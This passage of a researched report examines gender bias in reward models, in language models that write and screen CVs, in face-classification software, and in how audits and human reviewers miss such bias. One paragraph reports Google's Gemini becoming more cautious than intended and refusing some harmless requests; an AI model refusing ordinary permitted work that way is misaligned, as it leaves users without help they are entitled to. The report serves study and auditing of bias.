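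One of their tests, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of a short text. All five models scored the stereotyped version higher in 52% to 67% of the 242 gender pairs. On race, four models scored the anti-stereotyped version higher more often and one was neutral, so most of the overall scores looked close to unbiased.

The gender result extended beyond these five. The wider group included 16 dedicated reward models, which are built only to give scores. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the reverse.

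Another test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about somebody's occupation. The model ArmoRM-8B had the strongest leaning of the five towards gender stereotypes on StereoSet, at 67%, but on WinoGender it scored "she" above "he" in 51% of pairs, which is no clear preference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat this difference as a warning against relying on one test.

But the results may be compatible. A model that always preferred "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses could show no overall gender preference on WinoGender if the test contained equal numbers of each kind of job. The paper also reports a measure of preferences within each occupation, and ArmoRM-8B's figure is tiny. However, every reward model has its own scale, so a small figure does not prove that the bias is small.

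Among the 24 models with a published RewardBench score, higher scores did not go with less gender bias. The correlation between the score and avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, on a scale from −1 to 1. For race it was 0.56, so higher-scoring models tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes.

A developer can infer little about a model's gender bias from its RewardBench rank, whether high or low. The correlation of −0.37 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and it seems to come from mixing two kinds of model. Eleven of the 24 were language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and their scores on gender stereotypes clustered near zero. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.18, also not significant.

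Training a chatbot on scores from the model that best avoids stereotypes could make its answers less relevant. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most overall among the five models, scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. But when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the model strongly favoured the coherent sentences and no longer leaned against stereotypes overall.

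Because these results depend so much on wording, they may not predict behaviour in real use. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also examined only the scores and did not train any language models on them.

### Values inherited from pre-training

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, which developers then retrain to give scores. Christian and colleagues investigated how much of the original model remains after retraining. They had 10 leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Four of the reward models were built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. In one pair with the same developer and preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama version gave its highest to variations of "Freedom".

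The pattern held across many more words and questions. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about agency (achieving one's own goals), such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones gave them to words about communion (relationships with others), such as "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training.

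Christian and colleagues mention earlier research which found that writers of recommendation letters described women as more communal and less agentic than men. A reward model that favours words about agency might therefore score a typical description of a man above a typical description of a woman. The researchers did not test this, so the link to gender bias is only a plausible guess.

Researchers tested whether more ratings remove the inherited difference between Llama and Gemma reward models by training both on identical comparisons, a version of the unlimited-data test. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. To the extent that more ratings reduce it, the inherited bias is a failure of learning, unlike prejudice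 among the raters.

The language model that receives the rewards has a history too. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage of training. They asked each copy to write about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, and recorded how often the character was a woman. The last column converts their odds into percentages for an occupation where the original model chose a woman half the time:

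| After this stage | Odds of a female character, relative to the original model | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 76% |

Most of the shift came before preference training, and the later increases are small enough that they could be due to chance. Some of the first increase could come from prompt wording, because the original model could not follow instructions and needed a differently worded prompt.

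In this model, at least, the occupational stereotypes existed before preference training and persisted through every stage. Overall, the odds that a character was female were more than a thousand times higher for secretaries than for carpenters.

### How much of the bias comes from the raters?

The clearest evidence that ratings matter comes from experiments that change them. Gaebler and colleagues made preferences more stereotyped, and the resulting language models were more stereotyped too. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports that measured bias fell when three language models were trained on 8,000 dialogues in which the preferred answer was the less gender-biased one. Changing the ratings can therefore raise or lower a model's bias, but neither experiment shows how biased ordinary ratings are.

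Other results suggest that human ratings do not fully explain the bias. The five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely had partly overlapping preference data, yet their scores favoured different pronouns on WinoGender. One model scored "he" above "she" in 73% of pairs, while another scored "she" higher in 65%. If shared ratings were the main cause, the models should have leaned the same way. All five leaned towards gender stereotypes on StereoSet, but that could come from the ratings or from similar pre-training text.

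To separate the effect of the ratings from that of the underlying language model, researchers would have to train reward models from several language models on several sets of ratings, then run the same gender-swap test on all of them. They would also need to measure bias in the ratings by showing raters the same answers about Anna and about Adam. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) does something similar for images, examining gender and ethnic bias first in human preference data and then in the reward models trained on that data.

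Whether the bias comes mainly from the raters or from pre-training affects what developers should fix. If it comes mainly from the raters, the obvious remedies are better instructions, different raters or explicit criteria. If it comes mainly from pre-training, even perfectly fair raters might have to provide a very large number of comparisons to remove it, and choosing a different starting model could be cheaper.

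## What gender bias do language models show in hiring, and where does it enter?

In several studies, language models favour women on average when assessing job applicants. In others, they suggest lower pay for women or score them lower for jobs that few women do. The result depends heavily on what the model is asked, the occupation and how the test signals gender. Researchers know much less about which part of training produces these biases.

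### A test of both writing and screening

In November 2026 a team from Bocconi University in Milan published *Automating inequality?* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had language models write CVs and then had models screen them, since applicants and employers now both use such tools. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or 60 per model and occupation. The researchers varied only the applicant's gender. The plan registered two years earlier, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), also included a version in which the model is given no information about gender.

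The CVs generated for women put more weight on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier trained on the remaining text identified the intended gender 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) cautions that this figure applies to generated text and does not measure how often an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

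The differences in wording shrank when the model had details of the applicant's education and experience, probably because a model with little information has to invent most of the person and relies on a stereotype to do so. But the bias in screening remained even with the extra details.

Female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than male applicants in occupations where at most 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are women. Across all 98 occupations, the gap was close to zero.

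A gap of 2.7% sounds trivial, but it matters more when an employer uses a cutoff. Roughly:

gap in pass rates ≈ gap in points × share of applicants per point near the cutoff

Suppose the average score is 75, so that 2.7% is about 2 points, and 2.4% of applicants get each score near the cutoff. Lowering women's scores by 2 points then puts 4.8% of them below the cutoff. In the team's own hiring simulation, female candidates were also 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in the occupations with the fewest women.

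The bias entered both when models wrote documents and when they scored them. Models could score an identical document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, and the wording that models had chosen for women also affected the score. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged twice if she uses one chatbot to write her application and the employer uses another to score it.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, points out that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He wants audits to check each occupation separately. Evidence from real hiring supports this, though it concerns race rather than gender, and the software was not necessarily a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues,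 2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers. Earlier work that pooled a vendor's data had found little sign of unequal outcomes. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications had gone to positions where the algorithm's results put Black applicants at a legally significant disadvantage.

### Studies that find a preference for women

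Other audits find that models clearly favour women. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave models a job description and two CVs suited to it, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then swapped the names. The study covered 22 models, 70 professions and 30,800 decisions, according to Kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each model significantly favoured women.

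VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favour female candidates but disadvantage Black men. Knowledge at Wharton describes an audit in which models rated women and people of colour above White men when only names and pronouns differed. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and called the problem "overdebiasing".

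Carrasco Farré thinks the Bocconi result explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, because opposite biases cancel out and the average is not very informative. This is probably part of the explanation, since an auditor who picks mostly female-dominated occupations will find a preference for women. But it cannot explain Rozado's result, where the average over 70 professions was well away from zero in every model, so the tests must also differ in other ways.

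### Why the results disagree

The bias a study finds depends partly on which question the models are asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, on 120 real CVs. The models were asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. They were 14.46% more likely to recommend hiring a woman than a man with an identical CV, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average, though the overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. Most of these models would therefore appear biased against men in an audit that covered only hiring decisions, and against women in one that covered only pay.

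In the Bocconi study, the models also recommended lower salaries for women when the prompt stated the applicant's gender. The gap was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and could reach about $186 in occupations where the actual pay gap is especially large. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request may assume the answer is neutral, and would have no reason to suspect that a man gets a different one.

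The format of the answer can affect the bias a model shows as much as the question does. Rozado's models had to choose between two people. When both are equally good, even a slight preference decides the choice, whereas rounding to a score out of ten could hide it. In *FAIRE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku gave women's CVs slightly higher scores than men's for jobs in agriculture and sales. When it ranked candidates, however, it placed men higher, with an average rank of 1.37 against 1.63 for women.

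Results can also depend on how a test signals gender. Bocconi's main pay result comes from prompts that stated the applicant's gender outright. When the prompts used men's and women's names instead, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 leaned towards higher pay for women. Names also carry other information, such as age and social background, so the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

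In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous CVs and made a female and a male version of each for six racial or ethnic groups, without changing work history, education or skills. Real CVs contain more than a name, so besides varying the name, title and pronouns, they added stereotyped descriptions. "Mrs. Emily Walker" was an "understanding" professional and "Mr. Ryan Allen" a "technical" one. Five models estimated salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert. The male versions got a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

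A follow-up on 300 of the CVs separated the two signals for four of the models:

| What the researchers changed | Cases in which the male version raised the salary estimate |
|---|---|
| Name, title and pronouns, with identical descriptions | 4 of 8 |
| Descriptions, with identical name, title and pronouns | 8 of 8 |

Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A test that swaps only the name would therefore have missed much of the bias. Keita and colleagues wrote the CVs' stereotyped descriptions themselves, which makes the experiment somewhat artificial. This is less of a concern because the models in the Bocconi study produced similar wording unprompted.

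Deleting names from CVs does not prevent gender bias. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. The 18 models tested could infer gender from these details almost perfectly, mainly from the hobbies and activities, and they favoured CVs with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Differences between ethnic groups were larger than differences between the sexes. Asking the models to explain their decisions, which some employers do in the hope of making them fairer, sometimes made the disparities worse.

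The kind of model matters too. Some screening software turns the job advert and each CV into lists of numbers and retrieves the CVs closest to the advert, rather than asking a chatbot. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that some systems discriminated significantly by gender and race in a simulation of this method, especially against Black men. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which three such models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Chatbots may favour women because of the extra training that makes them chatbots, but the task is different as well, so a comparison within the same family of models would be much better evidence.

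### Does the bias appear before or after post-training?

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten openly downloadable models from different developers, each after pre-training (the base model) and again after post-training. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates, and the model had to choose one to interview. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age, which gave eight variants of each prompt. They ran every variant 20 times, ten with that candidate listed first and ten second, across 76 occupations.

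The models tended to favour women, Black applicants and younger applicants. Post-training moved the gender gap by an average of 1.1 percentage points in women's favour, but much of that came from a single model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, which favoured women by 3.3 points before post-training and 9.8 points afterwards. Excluding that model, the average shift was 0.5 points, which was statistically significant but tiny.

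Post-training changed age bias far more consistently than gender bias. It made the models 3.6 points less likely to pick older applicants, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. For one family, OLMo 3, the researchers could test copies from the intermediate stages, and they traced the age bias to fine-tuning on example answers, but they have no comparable result for gender. The stories that OLMo 3 wrote for Gadhia and colleagues suggest that gender bias also comes from fine-tuning, but a story about a secretary is weak evidence of how a model decides whom to interview.

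Bone and colleagues also measured how far the models agree, because an applicant whom one employer rejects can usually try another. They separated agreement about qualifications, measured by averaging over all eight demographic variants of a candidate, from agreement about how race, gender and age should change the answer. After post-training, the average correlation between two models rose by 0.377 on the first measure and 0.092 on the second, so most of the new agreement seems to come from models getting better at identifying the stronger candidate.

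That hurts the weaker candidate. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models were independent and each was as likely to favour one candidate as the other, about 1.1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Among the post-trained models, it averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The rate differed mainly by age, so there is little sign here that the models jointly excluded women.

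The Bocconi results show a weakness in the study's main estimate of the gender shift, which is a single figure for all 76 occupations. If post-training made models favor women less in male-dominated jobs and more in female-dominated ones, the two changes could cancel out and the figure would barely move. Most of the occupations also require a bachelor's degree, which excludes trades such as electrician where the gender imbalance is greatest. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that post-training does not usually create a large, general preference for women, but weak evidence about occupational stereotypes.

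### When a correction creates a new bias

The usual explanation for models that favour women is that developers overcorrect when they try to train out the prejudice against women in internet text. If that is right, the bias is a specification error, because the designer wants gender to make no difference but uses an instruction or training signal that promotes something else, such as better results for women.

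In the best-known case, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024, after requests for German soldiers of the Second World War had produced soldiers of several ethnicities. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The system did what its tuning rewarded, in situations its designers had not considered. Most of the complaints concerned ethnicity and the case did not involve hiring, but the same mechanism applies to gender and to hiring.

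In hiring, a general correction runs into trouble as soon as the original bias differs between jobs. If the correction raises every woman's score by the same amount, then:

new gap = old gap + correction

Take the Bocconi gaps as a starting point, and treat the percentages as if they simply add up:

| Correction to women's scores | Gap in male-dominated jobs | Gap in female-dominated jobs | Average |
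|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.7 | +2.7 | 0 |
| +2.7 | 0 | +5.4 | +2.7 |
| +20 | +17.3 | +22.7 | +20 |

No single correction removes both gaps, so the remedy has to either vary by occupation or remove the influence of gender itself. A developer who tracks only the average gap will measure zero and see nothing to correct.

When the Bocconi team told the models to favour women, women's scores rose by more than 20%, whatever the occupation. When they asked for gender neutrality instead, almost nothing changed. Carrasco Farré says that in his experience many companies rely on this sort of instruction. Gerszberg and colleagues found that a reminder about diversity and fairness reduced bias in some models but not in others. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The remaining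 bias favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

These experiments show that an instruction can overcorrect, but they don't show whether training has done the same. In principle, it could if raters favoured answers that are kind to women and the reward model learned that preference. According to PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*, Valerio Capraro of the University of Milan Bicocca and colleagues suspected that human feedback had taught ChatGPT to focus on including women in traditionally male spaces and protecting them from harm.

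The first half of that idea can be checked in hiring. If feedback had taught models to bring women into male-dominated work, women should do best in those jobs, but in the Bocconi study they did worst there. Newer models may differ from the ones Capraro tested, and scoring a CV is a different task, but this result is a real problem for the simplest version of the idea, as is the small average shift that Bone and colleagues found. Nemotron's jump from 3.3 to 9.8 points is what overcorrection would look like, so overcorrection may well have happened in some models. Even there, post-training changes many things at once, and Nemotron already favoured women before it began.

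Gerszberg and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they acknowledge is speculative. A model may overcompensate when the prompt looks like one that could draw a biased answer. This is at least plausible, because the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment usually described an undisguised comparison as a fairness or bias test when asked. If so, part of the preference for women is a product of the test and might disappear when a model screens ordinary applicants.

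A training experiment could settle more of this than another audit. Researchers could reverse Gaebler and colleagues' experiment with stereotyped preferences by training copies of one base model on preferences that increasingly favour women, then measuring the hiring gap in each occupation. This would show how strongly the preferences must favour women before a model overcorrects. Researchers would also need developers' preference data to find out whether commercial models were trained on such preferences.

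## Why does testing during training miss gender bias?

Developers test a model repeatedly during training and usually keep the version with the best score. That score normally measures accuracy across the whole test set. The tests reveal gender bias only if the team splits the results by gender, which requires knowing which people in the test set are women and having enough of them to compare. Having a person review the model's decisions later is a weak substitute, because bias rarely shows in a single case.

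### One overall score

The best-known demonstration comes from software that guesses whether a photographed person is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs of this kind, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many female politicians. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. The programs made these errors:

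| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Going by the first row, a company could describe its product as roughly 90% accurate and ready to sell. But IBM's 12.1% is an average, weighted by each group's share of the portraits:

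0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the politicians but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the program. The often-quoted error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men come from different programs, IBM's and Face++'s respectively. The largest gap within a single program was 34.4 percentage points, in IBM's.

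Splitting the results by gender alone would have revealed a problem but not how bad it was for darker-skinned women. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of women overall, but 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Gebru's *Race and Gender* compares this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work, but Black women for neither. The court rejected the claim that the company discriminated against Black women because it employed both women and Black people.

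Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They examined the South African portraits separately because these were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. In this group, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women but none of the men or lighter-skinned women.

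IBM's program also gave a confidence score with each answer, and the scores were lowest for darker-skinned women. The company could have seen a warning sign by comparing scores between groups, even before it knew which answers were wrong.

Subgroup testing works well in this case because a politician's gender is fairly easy to find out. It is less reliable in hiring, where the labels may reflect prejudice.

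### Test sets with few women

Teams often can't get useful separate results for women and men because the test set contains too few women. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, one standard set of celebrity photographs for testing face recognition was about 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Developers reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the figure down by race or gender.

A US government test set from 2015, IJB-A, was supposed to be geographically diverse. Of its 500 people, 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. If IBM's program had made the same errors in each group on a test set with that mix, its overall error rate would have been:

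0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

The program would have looked more than twice as good without any improvement.

Official testing had a similar blind spot. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, reported that nine gender-classification programs were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women's faces than on men's. The agency also used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Its tests could therefore detect the gender gap but not identify the group in which most of the errors probably occurred. The agency was starting another round of tests in 2017.

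### How many women does a test need?

Suppose a team wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points between women's and men's selection rates, and both rates are around 50%. By convention, the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of cases it needs in each group is roughly:

*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ gap²

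Here *p* is the average rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and 80% power. With *p* at 0.5 and the gap at 0.05, *n* is about 1,570, so the team needs about 1,570 women and 1,570 men. To detect a gap half as large, it needs four times as many.

Many test sets are far smaller. With 200 women and 200 men, the team would detect the 5-point gap only about 17% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be little evidence of fairness.

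The numbers grow quickly when the group of interest is a small part of the test set:

| Group | Share of the test set | Total cases needed to include 1,570 |
|---|---|---|
| Women in a balanced set | 50% | 3,140 |
| Women in a mostly male set | 10% | 15,700 |
| Darker-skinned women in a set like IJB-A | 4.4% | about 35,700 |

A larger comparison group partly makes up for the shortage, but it always reduces these totals by less than half. With 22 darker-skinned women and 297 lighter-skinned men, IJB-A could reliably reveal only gaps of about 31 points or more when rates were near 50%. The portraits in *Gender Shades* included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to detect a gap of about 11 points. That was plenty for gaps of 20 points or more, but a company that has reduced its gap to 3 points needs a much larger test to detect it.

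A gap of a given size between two error rates takes the most people to detect when the rates are around 50%. A team needs only about 430 people per group to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. It can also choose its cases deliberately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, instead of relying on a random sample to include enough women.

A gender-swap test needs even less data, because it compares each CV with a gender-swapped copy of itself. If swapping the name changes the decision for 10% of CVs, roughly 310 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap. But this test cannot replace one on real women and men.

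Testing many subgroups increases the risk of finding bias where none exists. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the system is fair, the team has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore choose the most important subgroups in advance or require stronger evidence from each comparison.

### Opposite biases that cancel

Testing can miss biases that point in opposite directions, even when the test set is large and balanced. In the Bocconi study, for example, the hiring models' biases cancelled out across occupations.

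The same can happen between two settings of one system. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a US state agency that used Google adverts to promote a website for people starting businesses, and wanted to reach women and men equally. The agency told Google to maximise clicks in one campaign and further activity on the website in another. Among viewers with a known gender, men received 55.0% of the first campaign's views and 48.6% of the second's. Neither departure from 50% looks like chance. If the campaigns had been the same size, the combined figure would have been 51.8%, and the agency could easily have missed that its choice of objective affected who saw the adverts.

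### When nobody recorded gender

A team can't compare results for women and men if it doesn't know each person's gender. Employers and platforms often have good reasons not to collect this information, including privacy. Auditors then infer gender, for example from first names, and some of their guesses are wrong.

Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller, because each group in the comparison now contains some members of the other. Let *a* be the share of people labelled as women who are really men, and *b* the share of people labelled as men who are really women. Then:

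measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true gap

If both shares are 10%, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4, and the auditor needs about 2,450 people per group to detect it instead of 1,570. If the labels are no better than coin tosses in a balanced population, *a* and *b* are both 50% and the measured gap is zero.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) proves a version of this for paired adverts and gives an example about race. Auditors target two adverts at 30,000 people, half of them Black and half White. The platform delivers one advert evenly and the other slightly more to White users, so Black users make up 50% of one audience and 43% of the other, a clearly significant gap of 7 points.

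Suppose the auditors have to infer race from surnames and addresses. On North Carolina's voter records, half of the people this method labelled as Black were not Black, and 14% of those it labelled as White were Black. With these errors, the same skew appears as a gap of only 2 points, which is not statistically significant, so the auditors would miss it.

The proof assumes that the platform treats people according to their true group, even when the auditor has mislabelled them. This may not hold in hiring. A screening model that reacts to first names can make the same mistakes as an auditor who guesses gender from first names, and the audit could then overstate the actual gap between women and men. Imana and colleagues mention an earlier study of Uber users in which using inferred race led to underestimates in some cases and overestimates in others.

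Imana and colleagues propose measuring the error rates on a dataset that records people's true group, then working backwards from the audit's totals to estimate the true numbers. In the example, this correction brings the gap back up to 6 points. It is a good way to estimate the size of a gap, but it cannot add evidence that a gap exists, because it magnifies random variation along with the gap. The paper's significance test treats the corrected numbers as direct counts, and Imana and colleagues leave uncertainty in the error rates to future work. Their finding that the correction detects more skew is therefore probably too optimistic. They also tested it only on simulated adverts, and only for race. Auditing more people or using more accurate labels would be safer.

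### Users of unknown gender

Some people have no gender label. Google sorts the users who see an advert into male, female and unknown, and auditors often leave out the unknown group. Corpus and Koenecke note that this group is not a random sample. Earlier research suggests that its members are more likely to be poor, since poorer people leave fewer traces online, or to have a non-binary gender identity.

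Leaving out people of unknown gender can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose 400 men, 400 women and 200 people of unknown gender see an advert. The known viewers are evenly split, but if everyone is either a man or a woman, the true share of men could be from 40% to 60%. Corpus and Koenecke narrowed this kind of range by simulating different assumptions about the missing people, such as an even split or the same mix as the known users. An auditor can do this with any dataset, and if the conclusion changes with the assumption, the data are not sufficient to support it.

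They also tried to correct the agency's campaigns without excluding anyone. Splitting the budget between adverts for men and adverts for women would have left out every unknown user, and Google does not let advertisers target that group separately. So they alternated between two arrangements, one with a campaign for women and another for men plus unknown users, and the second the other way round. The table shows men's share of the views among people with a known gender:

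| Who each campaign targeted | Maximising clicks | Maximising website activity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke describe the middle option as a compromise between skew and cost. This is reasonable on cost, since the option cost less per view than targeting one gender alone, though more than targeting everyone. The evidence on skew is weak because both changes from the original campaigns are small enough to be chance, and the new campaigns ran for six weeks in winter while the originals ran for 31 weeks from spring to autumn. The main benefit was that people without a gender label could still see the adverts.

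### Checks made once

A test result applies only to the version of a system that was tested. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had all released new versions within seven months of the *Gender Shades* audit. The original error rates no longer described the products on sale, and a favourable result would have been just as outdated.

Outcomes can also change while the settings stay the same. In the agency's campaign to maximise website activity, men's share of the views fluctuated from week to week without a consistent trend, so the result of a single check could have depended on the week chosen. Corrections need checking as well. When Corpus and Koenecke gave adverts for men and adverts for women equal budgets, a slight skew towards women became a slight skew towards men. They recommend updating the budgets continually as prices change.

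Checking often produces more false alarms, for the same reason that checking many subgroups does. A team that tests a fair system every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Pooling several weeks of data before raising an alarm reduces that number but delays the discovery of a real problem.

### Do human reviewers catch what the tests miss?

Companies and lawmakers often rely on a person to catch what testing misses. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) notes that the EU's AI Act depends on human oversight to make AI-supported decisions safe.

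Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants used an ordinary system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice, and their oversight did not prevent the ordinary system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality.

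The EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team, reported that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. In a later account (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the team stressed that the overseers followed good and bad advice equally often, and concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both findings can hold, because people can ignore most of the advice from both systems, in which case their own preferences decide the outcome.

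A simple model shows when a reviewer helps. Suppose the reviewer accepts the system's decision in most cases and decides a share *r* of them independently:

final gap = (1 − *r*) × system's gap + *r* × reviewer's gap

If the system has a 10-point gap in selection rates and a reviewer with no gap decides 30% of cases, the final gap is 7 points. It stays at 10 points if the reviewer's own gap is 10 points, and rises to 13 if the reviewer's gap is 20. Frequent agreement between the reviewer and the system is therefore weak evidence that the system is fair, because they may share the same bias.

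Even a fair and attentive reviewer would struggle to notice a moderate gap, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own. A recruiter who handled 30 applications a day, half of them from women, would need about 105 working days to see 1,570 women and 1,570 men, and would have to remember how each one fared.

In an article for The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers mention British child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. An expert can compare such advice with the facts about a particular family, whereas discrimination often becomes visible only across many cases. This may explain why people catch some errors but not others. The researchers also report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

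The evidence on hiring is still limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment in Denmark, say that few researchers have directly compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by the two together. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is large, but professionals may behave differently when their decisions affect real applicants.

### Which monitoring practices have evidence behind them?

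Testing systems on each subgroup, publishing the results and then retesting has the best record of reducing bias. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for this group.

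That comparison makes general technical progress a less likely explanation, though the sample was only five companies, and they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The retest also used the same politicians' portraits, so the companies could have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. The results date from 2018 and do not show how well today's products work. Still, such large improvements within months suggest that the companies could have fixed the errors earlier if they had measured them.

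In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, changing the AI reduced gender bias, but putting a person in charge of the ordinary system did not prevent discrimination. This supports correcting such systems before anyone uses them, though it does not show that human review is always useless. Walter recommends relying on oversight only if tests show that it works.

An employer could run such a test fairly cheaply by placing pairs of applications that differ only in gender among recruiters' ordinary work. The man's application would carry a favourable recommendation and the woman's an unfavourable one, and the employer would count how often recruiters reversed the unfavourable recommendations. The two applications in each pair would have to go to different recruiters, because anyone who saw both would probably guess the test's purpose.

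## How can a system become biased by learning from its own decisions?

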